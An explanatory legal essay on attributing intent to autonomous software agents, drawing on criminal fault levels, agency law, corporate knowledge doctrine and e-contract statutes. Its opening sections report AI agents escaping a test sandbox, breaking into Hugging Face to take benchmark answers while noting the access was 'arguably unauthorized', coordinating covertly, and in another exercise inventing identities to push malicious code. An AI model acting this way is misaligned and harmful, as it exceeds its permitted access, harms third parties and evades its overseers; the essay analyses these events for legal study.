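# How law attributes intent to actions taken by autonomous software agents

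## What intent means in law, and why software agents make it hard to find

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. The difference between murder and manslaughter can depend on what the killer meant to happen, and cancelling an order on an exchange is ordinary business unless the trader planned to cancel it when he placed it. Lawyers developed these rules for people and later extended them to companies. Software agents, programs that choose and carry out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one, now make contracts, trade securities, set prices and operate computer systems. When an agent does something that is unlawful only if someone intended it, a court must decide whose state of mind matters and how to establish it.

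OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran into this problem in July 2026 while using a benchmark named ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could break into software. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them in a closed environment whose only link to the outside was a service for installing software packages. The models exploited a flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took solutions to the test from a production database. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, stresses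 that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

If an employee had done the same thing by hand, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, would very likely apply. It makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorization and obtain information from it. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test and to lower the safeguards, but nothing in OpenAI's published accounts suggests that any of them wanted a break-in at another company. Judging by their logs, the models come closer to the required state of mind. OpenAI's fuller account a month later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), quotes one agent's logged reasoning as including the words "This is arguably unauthorized", and the intrusion continued anyway. If an employee had written that line, it would be strong evidence against them. But nobody can prosecute a model, and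 in August, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) pointed out in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court had yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

Courts may soon have to decide how intent applies to software agents. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that the company "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California filed its own suit in November, alleging that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and had missed warnings, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The state's argument concerns what people at the company knew or should have known.

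### The four levels of fault

"Intent" is an imprecise word, and American criminal lawyers usually replace it with more precise terms. The *Model Penal Code* is a template criminal statute that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners, wrote for state legislatures to adapt. In *Stated Culpability Requirements*, England (2022) counts twenty-five states whose provisions on fault show the Code's influence. The Code has four levels of fault. A crime's mens rea, the state of mind that the prosecution must prove in addition to the act, is normally one of them.

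A person acts purposely when causing a certain result is his "conscious object". Someone who shoots at an enemy from a great distance, hoping to kill him but expecting to miss, has killed purposely if the enemy dies. A person acts knowingly when he is "aware that it is practically certain" that his conduct will cause the result, whether or not he wants it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses the English Law Commission's example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die but not aiming to kill them.

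Recklessness requires less. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and the disregard must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* retells the California case of *People v. Knoller*. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs with a record of about thirty threatening or out-of-control incidents. She ignored repeated advice to muzzle and train them, and they killed a neighbour in the hallway of her building. California tried her under its own murder statute, but the facts fit the Code's definition of recklessness well. A negligent person fails to notice such a risk when he should have, and that failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. An owner of the same dogs who had missed every sign of danger would be negligent.

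Some of the Code's smaller rules are important for software. If a statute names no level of fault, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, so carelessness in setting up a program is a crime only if the legislature has made it one. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they believe it does not. A purpose generally counts even when it is conditional, as programmers' plans nearly always are, since a program consists largely of instructions about what to do if something happens.

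Most serious crimes require purpose, knowledge or recklessness, all of which depend on what a person actually had in mind. Only negligence, the lowest level of fault, can rest on what a person failed to consider. If a software agent does something that no human foresaw, no person obviously had the state of mind that most serious crimes require.

### Outward agreement and actual states of mind

Contracts also require intent, because they require agreement, but courts look for it in the parties' outward words and conduct. The standard American example took place in a restaurant in McKenney, Virginia, on a Saturday night in December 1952. A. H. Zehmer wrote on the back of a guest check that he and his wife would sell their 471.6-acre farm to W. O. Lucy for $50,000, and both Zehmers signed. Lucy took the paper and hired a lawyer to examine the title, but Zehmer then refused to sell. He claimed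 that the men had been drinking, that the document was a joke meant to bluff Lucy into admitting he did not have the money, and that he had whispered this to his wife before she signed.

In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (Buchanan, 1954), Virginia's highest court did not believe Zehmer's story that he was joking. The men had discussed the sale for forty minutes or more, and Zehmer had rewritten the note to change "I" to "We" so that his wife could sign as well. The court also held that the story would not have helped him even if it were true. "The mental assent of the parties is not requisite", Buchanan wrote, because the law looks to the reasonable meaning of a person's words and acts. A hidden meaning matters only if the other side knows about it. Because Zehmer had whispered that he was joking so that Lucy would not hear, the Zehmers had to sell.

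Lawyers call this an objective test. It suits software fairly well, because a reasonable person can interpret a program's messages whether or not there is a mind behind them.

Criminal courts mostly apply a subjective test, based on what the defendant actually had in mind. English judges applied an objective test in 1961, in *DPP v Smith*, holding that a person intends the natural consequences of his act. Ashton recounts that English law soon abandoned that position because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Nobody can observe a state of mind, so proof of subjective intent is nearly always circumstantial. The trial judge in another English murder case, *R v Moloney*, told the jurors that they "cannot take the top of a man's head off" and must go by what he did, what he said and the surrounding circumstances.

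In practice the two tests often lead to the same result, because the more obvious a danger was, the harder it is to believe a defendant who says he didn't foresee it. The results differ when the denial is sincere. A jury that believes a defendant honestly missed an obvious danger has to acquit him of causing the harm knowingly, whereas Zehmer would have been bound by his contract even if the court had believed he was joking.

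### Attribution, imputation and inference

Arguments about software agents often run together three things that a court may do, and each of them needs different facts.

Attribution means treating a system's act or output as the act of a particular person or company. If a court held that the break-in at Hugging Face was OpenAI's access because OpenAI had built and run the models, it would be attributing the act to OpenAI, but it would not yet have found anything about OpenAI's state of mind. The nonprofit's complaint relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law's help to the nonprofit is limited because, as worded, it does not establish that the defendant had the knowledge that the state's hacking statute also requires.

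Imputation means treating one person's knowledge or intent as belonging to another. Companies have no minds, so when a court finds that a company knew something, it has usually imputed an employee's knowledge to the company. According to OpenAI's own report, one of its internal teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules in late May 2026, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand that this was going on. Whether OpenAI knew depends on whether the team's knowledge counts as the company's.

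Imputation can only transfer a state of mind that somebody already has. Corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a formulation quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. Some courts go further and combine what several employees knew, as Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent*. That makes some sense for knowledge, because facts known to different people can be pieced together, but it is much harder to see how several innocent purposes could add up to a guilty one.

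Inferring intent means concluding from evidence, such as conduct, design or circumstances, that a person had a certain intent. Just Security compares two American prosecutions. Prosecutors charged the managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site, with facilitating prostitution. They showed that staff had edited advertisements to remove explicit language and had coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators, and a jury convicted three of the officers. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. The government dropped that case four days into the trial without saying why. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the contrast suggests that tailoring a product to unlawful use is far better evidence of purpose than offering a general product while knowing that some customers abuse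 it.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

Inferring intent from a program's design works best when somebody wrote down what the program was to do. A deterministic program follows rules its programmer fixed in advance and always gives the same output for the same input. An investigator can read those rules and ask the programmer what they were for.

A program that acts partly at random can still be easy to deal with if a person wrote its rules. About a decade before the Hugging Face incident, the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a bot $100 in bitcoin a week to buy random items from an illegal online market for display in a Swiss gallery. Vice counted thirteen purchases, of which twelve were legal and one was ecstasy. The police seized the exhibit and later returned it without the drugs, and no one faced charges. Geere's *Robot seized and released after buying ecstasy online* quotes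 a police spokesperson, who explained that the group "never intended to sell it or consume it". The authorities could focus on the artists rather than the bot because the artists had chosen the market and the rule and could say what the bot was for.

A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards, not from rules a person wrote. Its model may contain trillions of numerical values adjusted by training, none of which records an instruction to do the thing that caused the harm. Its behaviour also varies. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. Most of the runs went as planned, but in ten of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst, the agent invented identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. It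 "was never instructed to deceive", according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

OpenAI's investigation shows where such behaviour can come from. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Earlier training had also rewarded some complex forms of cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat again. People chose the tasks, rewards and safeguards, but there is no published evidence that anyone chose the break-in. Examining the design will therefore reveal real human decisions, but they will be much more general than the act.

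### No legal person to blame

The difficulty is greater because a program cannot answer for itself. Software is not a legal person, meaning a being or body that can hold rights and duties and appear in court as a party. The *Model Penal Code* counts as a "person" any human being and, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, and it defines an "act" as a bodily movement. The European Parliament suggested a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots in 2017. Gervais and Nay note that the law of several US states allows an AI system to run a limited liability company, but in that arrangement the legal person is the company, not the software.

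Ashton points out that the deployer of a software agent, meaning the person or company that puts it to work, cannot be an accessory to what the agent does. A person who knowingly helps or encourages a human criminal is guilty as an accessory, but that guilt depends on the other party having committed a crime, and a program cannot commit one. A deployer who deliberately uses a program to commit a crime is guilty in the ordinary way, as with any other tool. If the deployer did not aim at the harm, a prosecutor has to show that the deployer's own state of mind meets the level of fault in the statute.

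Legal scholars disagree about whether a court can attribute intent to a program. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs are agents without intentions, so a court must find the responsible human beings and judge their conduct. Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law has always been a tool for allocating responsibility, and that a court can treat a program's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold a person or company responsible for it. Neither side wants to put the program itself on trial, but they differ over what the agent's remark about "arguably unauthorized" access could prove. Under Ayres and Balkin's view, the remark is evidence only of what OpenAI's staff could have foreseen or caught, while under Gervais and Nay's it might help to show that the intrusion itself was intentional. Gervais and Nay's view is easier to accept in contract law, where Zehmer's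 private thoughts were already irrelevant, than in a criminal court, where a defendant could go to prison for a purpose that no human being had.

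## Agency law: how a principal answers for an agent's acts and knowledge

Agency law has long held one person responsible for what another did and knew. If a shop assistant sells a coat, the shop's owner must hand it over. If a driver injures someone on his delivery round, his employer pays. These rules are an obvious place to look when a program does work that an employee used to do. The standard American account is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It summarizes rules that judges made. It is not a statute, so courts don't have to follow it, but they often do.

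### Consent and authority

For an agency relationship to exist, the principal must show that she wants the agent to act for her and under her control, and the agent must agree. They need no written contract, and the agent can work for free. The agent gains the power to change the principal's legal position and in return owes her loyalty.

The extent of that power depends on the agent's authority. Suppose a hotel owner tells her buyer to spend up to $10,000 on furniture. The buyer has actual authority to place an order if, when he places it, he reasonably believes from what the owner has said and done that she wants him to. He has authority to order $9,000 of chairs and, because the job requires it, to hire a van to collect them.

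Apparent authority depends on what the outsider believes. If the owner privately cuts the limit to $5,000 and the buyer orders $9,000 of chairs anyway, the buyer has no actual authority. But a furniture maker who has filled such orders for years and hasn't heard of the new limit can still hold the owner to the sale. The maker's belief must be reasonable, and it must come from something the owner did, such as paying the earlier bills, rather than from the buyer's word alone. The same reasoning appears in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, where a private reservation could not undo what the other side reasonably understood.

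### When the agent's knowledge counts as the principal's

Under the Restatement, a court imputes to the principal any fact that the agent knows or has reason to know, if it is material to the agent's duties. If a hotel's buyer learns that the chairs he is buying for it have a dangerous fault, the hotel has notice of the fault even if he never mentions it. Without this rule, a principal could benefit from employing agents who kept quiet.

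The imputation rule helps settle what OpenAI knew before its models broke into Hugging Face. If the team that saw an agent reach the internet in May 2026 was responsible for watching for such behaviour, OpenAI had notice of it then, regardless of what its leaders understood. But the team had seen an agent break the rules of a test, and the break-in at another company came later. The law would therefore treat OpenAI as having known of a risk, which is closer to recklessness than to an intention to break in.

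The Restatement makes an exception for an agent who acts against the principal. A bank does not know about an embezzlement merely because the cashier who is stealing from it knows. The exception applies only if the agent intends to act solely for his own purposes or someone else's. A sales manager who lies to customers to earn a bonus is usually not covered, because the company gains from the sales too. The exception also does not apply when an outsider has dealt with the principal in good faith, or when the principal knowingly keeps the benefit of what the agent did.

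Under a further rule, called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer took every care and had forbidden the act. An employee leaves that scope when he follows an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A driver who speeds to finish his deliveries is still within it, but one who takes the van to another town to see a friend probably isn't. Both this rule and the exception for disloyal agents depend on what the agent was trying to do.

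### How companies acquire intent

Respondeat superior began as a rule about paying compensation. The Supreme Court approved its use in criminal law in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). An assistant traffic manager at the railroad had arranged secret rebates for sugar shippers, which a federal statute prohibited, and the trial court fined the company $108,000. The railroad argued that punishing it punished its shareholders, who had authorised no crime. The Court answered that a company can act only through its agents and profits from what they do, so the law could punish it for their knowledge and intent. The statute expressly treated an employee's act as the carrier's own, but federal courts later applied the same reasoning to statutes with no such clause.

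Courts have held companies criminally liable for the acts of employees well below senior management. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the purchasing agent of a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier who would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. Hilton had a policy against such threats, and the agent's superiors had told him to follow it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still upheld the company's conviction under antitrust law. The *Model Penal Code* is narrower. For many offences, it allows a company to be convicted only if the board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime.

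In each of these cases, at least one employee had the whole guilty state of mind. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) dealt with knowledge divided among several employees. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer of a Boston branch withdrew more than that by handing one teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller sum, and the bank did not report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both.

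The appeals court approved that instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so. But it did not let the jury find wilfulness, the intent the crime required, by adding together innocent pieces of knowledge. The jury had to find either an employee who had the specific intent or what the trial judge called "flagrant organizational indifference" to the reporting duty. The court found enough evidence of such indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether these odd withdrawals needed a report.

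Critics have raised two objections to adding together what different employees know. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that the case had created a doctrine almost by accident, since its facts are better explained by the much older idea of wilful blindness, which treats a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it. The other objection is that the doctrine is unfair, because if no employee ever connected the facts, nobody decided to break the law and the company is being punished for poor communication. A federal appeals court in Washington took this concern seriously in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, and set aside a verdict because the trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew.

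The critics seem right about intent, and the Bank of New England court largely agreed with them. Adding up employees' knowledge is easier to defend where a statute requires a company to find something out, as the reporting law did. But even the broadest version of the doctrine combines only what people know, so it can't attribute knowledge to a company whose programs hold all the relevant facts and whose employees know none of them.

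### Why the Restatement treats a program as a tool

A program cannot be an agent under the Restatement, because an agent must be a legal person. The official commentary excludes animals and inanimate objects for the same reason. According to the commentary, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." A program's malfunction therefore has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other tool, even if neither the user nor the designer expected it. The words "at present" suggest that this could change, but the Institute has not replaced them since 2006.

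Treating software as a tool makes the rule for attributing acts simple and often strict. When a person uses a tool to send an order, the order is hers. A hotel owner can sometimes escape a contract by showing that her human buyer exceeded his authority and that the seller should have realised it. If the buyer is a tool, it has no authority to exceed, so she must look for an excuse elsewhere in contract law. A program also can't go off on an errand of its own, as the driver with the van did.

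The strictness no longer applies when the harm is accidental. An employer must pay for harm caused by a careless driver it employs even if the employer was not careless, but the owner of an ordinary tool generally pays only if she was at fault, for instance in how she chose, maintained or supervised it. Someone injured by a program may therefore have a harder case than someone injured by an employee doing the same job, which would benefit companies that replace staff with software.

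The larger gap concerns knowledge. If a human buyer learned that a batch of chairs was stolen and bought them anyway, the law would treat the hotel as knowing it too. If the hotel's purchasing program processes an email revealing the theft and buys the chairs, there is no agent whose knowledge a court could impute to the hotel. Some rules don't require actual knowledge. A formal notice sent to the address a company has set up for notices takes effect whether or not anybody reads it, and a person may have "reason to know" a fact she never learned. Where the law does require actual knowledge, the court must find a human being who had it, and in a Singapore dispute over the trading platform Quoine, judges looked to what the programmer knew.

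*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) illustrates this gap with a hypothetical. A user asks a program for a report on market trends. The program starts several other programs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The programs cannot be sued. Liability for contributing to infringement generally requires specific knowledge or wilful blindness, and the user knew only that he had asked for a report. If a human research assistant had hired people to do the copying, a court could have imputed the assistant's knowledge to the user.

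*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can confirm that someone gave a software agent access to a system, but cannot establish the legal authority under which the agent acted. Actual authority depends on what the principal wanted, which can differ from what a password lets the program reach.

### Applying agency rules to software anyway

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer, proposed letting courts treat a program as its user's agent without making it a legal person. The program would have actual authority for the tasks its user deployed it to do, and apparent authority when the user presented it to outsiders as able to deal with them on the user's behalf.

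One advantage they claim for agency rules is a fairer division of losses from mistakes. They distinguish cases in which the user set the program's rules carelessly from cases in which the program malfunctioned or wrongly inferred what the user would accept. If the law treats the program as a tool, all of its offers are the user's offers. Under agency rules, a court could also ask whether the other side reasonably believed that the user had authorised the deal. A customer who noticed an airline's booking program selling business-class seats for a few dollars would have trouble claiming to have reasonably believed that the airline had authorised the price.

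Chopra and White also argue, more radically, that a program can know things. On their account, it knows a true fact if it obtained the information by a reliable process, has ready access to it, and can use it in doing its job. The ordinary rule of imputation then attributes that knowledge to the program's user. When Google scanned the text of Gmail messages to place advertisements, it answered privacy complaints by saying that no human read the messages. Chopra and White replied that if Google's programs knew what the messages contained, Google knew it as well.

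Roman law offers a precedent for agents without legal personality, since slaves had none yet ran much of Rome's commerce. As Mukherjee and Chang recount, a master could give a slave a *peculium*, a fund to manage. If the slave traded on the master's direct orders, creditors could recover the whole debt from the master, but if the slave traded with the fund on his own initiative, they could recover only up to its value. The master's liability thus depended on how much he had authorised. Some writers on software have suggested attaching a similar fund, or an insurance policy, to each program.

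Roman practice shows that agency can work when the agent lacks legal personality, but it cannot show that imputation works when the agent may have no mind, which is the most important question here. The law denied a Roman slave rights, but he was a human being who could know things, lie and intend harm as well as his master could.

Opponents of the proposal first object that a program cannot agree to serve anyone, and that a duty of loyalty means little to something nobody can sue or shame. Chopra and White can reply that consent and loyalty mostly govern relations between principal and agent, whereas disputes about software are usually with outsiders. The law already lets children act as agents even though they can escape many of their own contracts. But outsiders do lose some protection, because a human agent who claims authority he lacks must normally compensate the person he misled, and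 a program has no money to do so. A compulsory fund or insurance would solve that problem, though only a legislature is likely to set one up.

Mukherjee and Chang object that the 2011 theory fits predictable tools, such as an online shop that closely follows its owner's instructions. Modern software agents, they argue, interpret broad goals and devise their own plans, which obscures the link between the user's intent and the result. They describe the change fairly, but it doesn't obviously count against agency law, which exists because human agents use their discretion. Gervais and Nay, who defend a similar approach under the name "non-personal agents", note that agency law routinely holds principals to acts they neither foresaw nor wanted. The real difficulty is setting the limits of the agent's authority. A human agent's authority is limited to what he reasonably believes his principal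 wishes, and it is unclear what would replace that belief in a learning system.

Chopra and White's rule could also attribute too much knowledge to a company. A large company's programs may have ready access to billions of documents. If everything they can use counts as the company's knowledge, the company will "know" about nearly every defect, fraud and infringement recorded in its files, and the objection to Bank of New England will apply on a far larger scale. The requirement that the information serve the program's own job helps to limit this. The rule makes sense in civil disputes, where the question is which side should bear the loss when one side's system had the warning. It is much harder to accept as a basis for convicting a company of a crime that requires knowledge.

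### Whose act it was in three recent disputes

Courts and tribunals have so far decided cases without adopting the proposal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the site correctly stated that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. When Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

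In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the tribunal called Air Canada's argument "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. As Blycha and colleagues note, the tribunal rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the statement was Air Canada's own. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the statement accurate, and awarded Moffatt about $650 in damages plus interest and fees. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal did not have to decide what the chatbot or the airline knew. The decision does not bind other courts, but Air Canada's argument would have failed under agency law too, because an employer answers for its staff's careless statements to customers.

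*Mobley v. Workday* (2024) concerns a company whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday and was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night and less than an hour after applying. He accused Workday of intentional discrimination based on race and age, and of using tools with a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantaged applicants by race, age and disability regardless of anyone's intent.

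In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, but the federal discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed on that basis in July 2024. In her order, which the law firm Seyfarth quotes, Lin accepted that a spreadsheet or an email program is not an agent, because nobody has delegated responsibility to it. Workday could be an agent because its tools allegedly performed "a traditional hiring function of rejecting candidates". The agent in this reasoning is the company, a legal person, and the software's autonomy matters only as evidence of how much of the hiring decision employers had delegated to the company.

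Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Agency law could make Workday liable alongside the employers, but it couldn't supply an intent to discriminate that no person was alleged to have. In June 2026 she allowed further claims under California law. By then, Workday was not contesting that it trained and operated the tools from California and that the rejections originated there, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings decided which claims could proceed and left open whether the tools discriminated.

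The clearest judicial statement that a software agent is a tool came a few weeks later, in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for users. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and in March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have kept the assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued.

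In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Perplexity argued that its assistant "has no 'intent' apart from what the user directs it to do", so any intent was the user's. Amazon replied that the assistant acted autonomously and that its acts were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed it. On 4 August, Judge Milan Smith, writing for the Ninth Circuit, sided with Perplexity and lifted the injunction. He reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". On the evidence before the court, the user was the person who accessed Amazon, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves mean that Perplexity had entered Amazon's servers.

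Because of that finding, the court did not reach the questions of intent and authorization. Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. He worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. He left open the possibility that a different record would show that Perplexity controlled the assistant closely enough to gain entry itself, and the court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

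Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control and left unclear when an operator answers for its agent (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence about its own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If new evidence about those servers shows more control than the judges assumed, it could reopen the question that Smith left undecided.

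The Workday and Perplexity rulings are hard to reconcile on the facts alone, since in both cases the maker's system decided what to do next for a customer. Most of the difference comes from the statutes. Mobley needed to show only that employers had delegated a function to Workday. Amazon sued under a law that also carries prison terms, and it had to show that Perplexity itself had entered Amazon's computers.

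Smith's reasoning would help OpenAI less than it helped Perplexity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been set to work by OpenAI's own staff, not by a customer, so if the agents were tools, OpenAI was the one using them. That would settle whose access it was, but not whether the access was intentional. Agency law could impute to the company only the intentions of its staff.

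## Electronic contracts: where the intention to be bound comes from

The problem of unsupervised software arose in contract law long before it arose in criminal law. By the 1990s, manufacturers' computers were sending orders to suppliers' computers, which accepted them and arranged delivery. A contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and each is supposed to express somebody's will. If a car maker's computer ordered brake pads at three in the morning, nobody at either company knew about it, so a company that regretted the deal could argue that it had never agreed to it.

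Legislators answered this argument by finding the intention in what people did earlier, when they set up the program and put it to work. This approach is easier to apply to contracts than to crimes because the test of agreement is objective. A company must have accepted that its program's messages would bind it, but it need not have wanted the particular order.

### The American statutes

The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). The Conference, whose members the states appoint, wrote it as a template for legislatures, and every state except New York has enacted a version. UETA stops people from rejecting a record or signature merely because it is electronic, but leaves most of contract law unchanged. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can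 infer that agreement from the circumstances.

UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. Despite the name, the official comment describes it as a tool with "no independent volition of its own".

The drafters assumed that such a program could act only within its preset programming. But they thought it conceivable that, within the Act's useful life, programs would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", learning from experience and even devising new instructions for themselves. If they did, courts could interpret the definition to take account of the new capabilities.

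Programs of that kind now exist, and the comment leaves open what courts should do about them. The definition already covers a learning system, because it depends on the absence of human review and not on how the program works. A court could apply the same rules as before, or read the comment as an invitation to treat these programs as more than tools. The Act contains no rules for the second case, so the first approach seems safer.

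Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one, for instance when a shopper clicks a button she knows will complete the purchase and is free not to click. According to the comment, when machines make a contract "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine".

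That explanation fits the programs the drafters had in mind. In their example, a car maker's computer sends an order when it receives information within preset parameters, and the supplier's computer accepts because the order falls within its own parameters. Somebody at each company chose those parameters, so each company meant to make roughly this contract whenever the conditions were met.

The programming of a learning system is much weaker evidence of what its user intended. A hotel that tells such a system to keep the building supplied intends to buy supplies and to let the program settle the details. A court can still find a contract, much as it holds people to documents they signed without reading. But the hotel's instruction shows that it accepted the risk of being held to the program's orders, and very little about what it knew or wanted when the program placed any particular order.

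Under Section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comment, a person's acts include those of her electronic agent, so the record cannot be attributed to the machine. In one of the comment's examples, someone has programmed a computer to order goods when it receives certain stock information. The computer sends a purchase order bearing its owner's name, and both the order and the signature are the owner's. UETA defines a signature as something a person adopts "with the intent to sign", so the single decision to set up the program again provides the intent for every signature that follows.

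The comment is less clear about which person it means. It refers to the one "operating or programing the machine", and in 1999 a single company often did both. A hotel today may use a purchasing agent that a software company built, updates and runs on its own servers. Section 9 gives a court no method for choosing between the hotel and the software company, and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity showed that much can depend on such a choice.

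Section 10 has two rules about errors in messages between the parties. The first applies if the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. A party that followed the procedure can avoid the effect of an error that the other party would have caught by following it too.

The second rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website. She can get out of the contract if the site gave her no chance, such as a confirmation screen, to prevent or correct the mistake. She must also report the mistake promptly, return the goods or follow the seller's instructions about them, and not have benefited from them. A shop cannot remove this protection in its terms and conditions.

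The second rule covers only human mistakes. The comment calls an electronic agent's own mistake a "system error". If the parties had not agreed on a procedure that would have caught the error, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

Congress added a matching federal rule in 2000 in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). Under section 101(h), a contract cannot lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent nearly copies UETA's but specifies that human review need only be absent at the time of the action, so a manager who reads the orders the next morning doesn't take them outside the rule. E-SIGN does not define when an action is attributable to someone, so courts must look to state law, including section 9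 of UETA.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005) has similar rules for trade between countries. Article 12 protects a contract from the objection that no person reviewed what an automated system did. Article 14 lets a person who makes an input error on another party's system withdraw the mistaken part of the message, on conditions much like UETA's. The Convention was in force in 18 states by mid-2024, and Saudi Arabia's cabinet approved joining it in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Convention Boosts Confidence in Saudi Arabia's Cross-Border E-Commerce Transactions* (2026).

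The UN Commission on International Trade Law, which prepared the Convention, later returned to the subject because newer systems were harder to predict and explain. In July 2024 it adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislatures, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide to each article. The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, whether or not its output is deterministic. The drafters avoided calling systems "autonomous" or their outputs "decisions" because either word might imply that a system has a will of its own.

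Under Article 5, the basic rule on validity, a contract is not invalid or unenforceable solely because no person reviewed the actions that formed it. It can still fail for other reasons, for example because the parties had agreed that a person must approve every order.

Article 7 covers attribution in more detail than UETA. The parties can agree on their own procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. The drafters had in mind businesses that rely on other companies' systems and have little control over how those systems work. If a hotel orders supplies through a software company's purchasing agent, the software company does not become the buyer merely by operating the agent.

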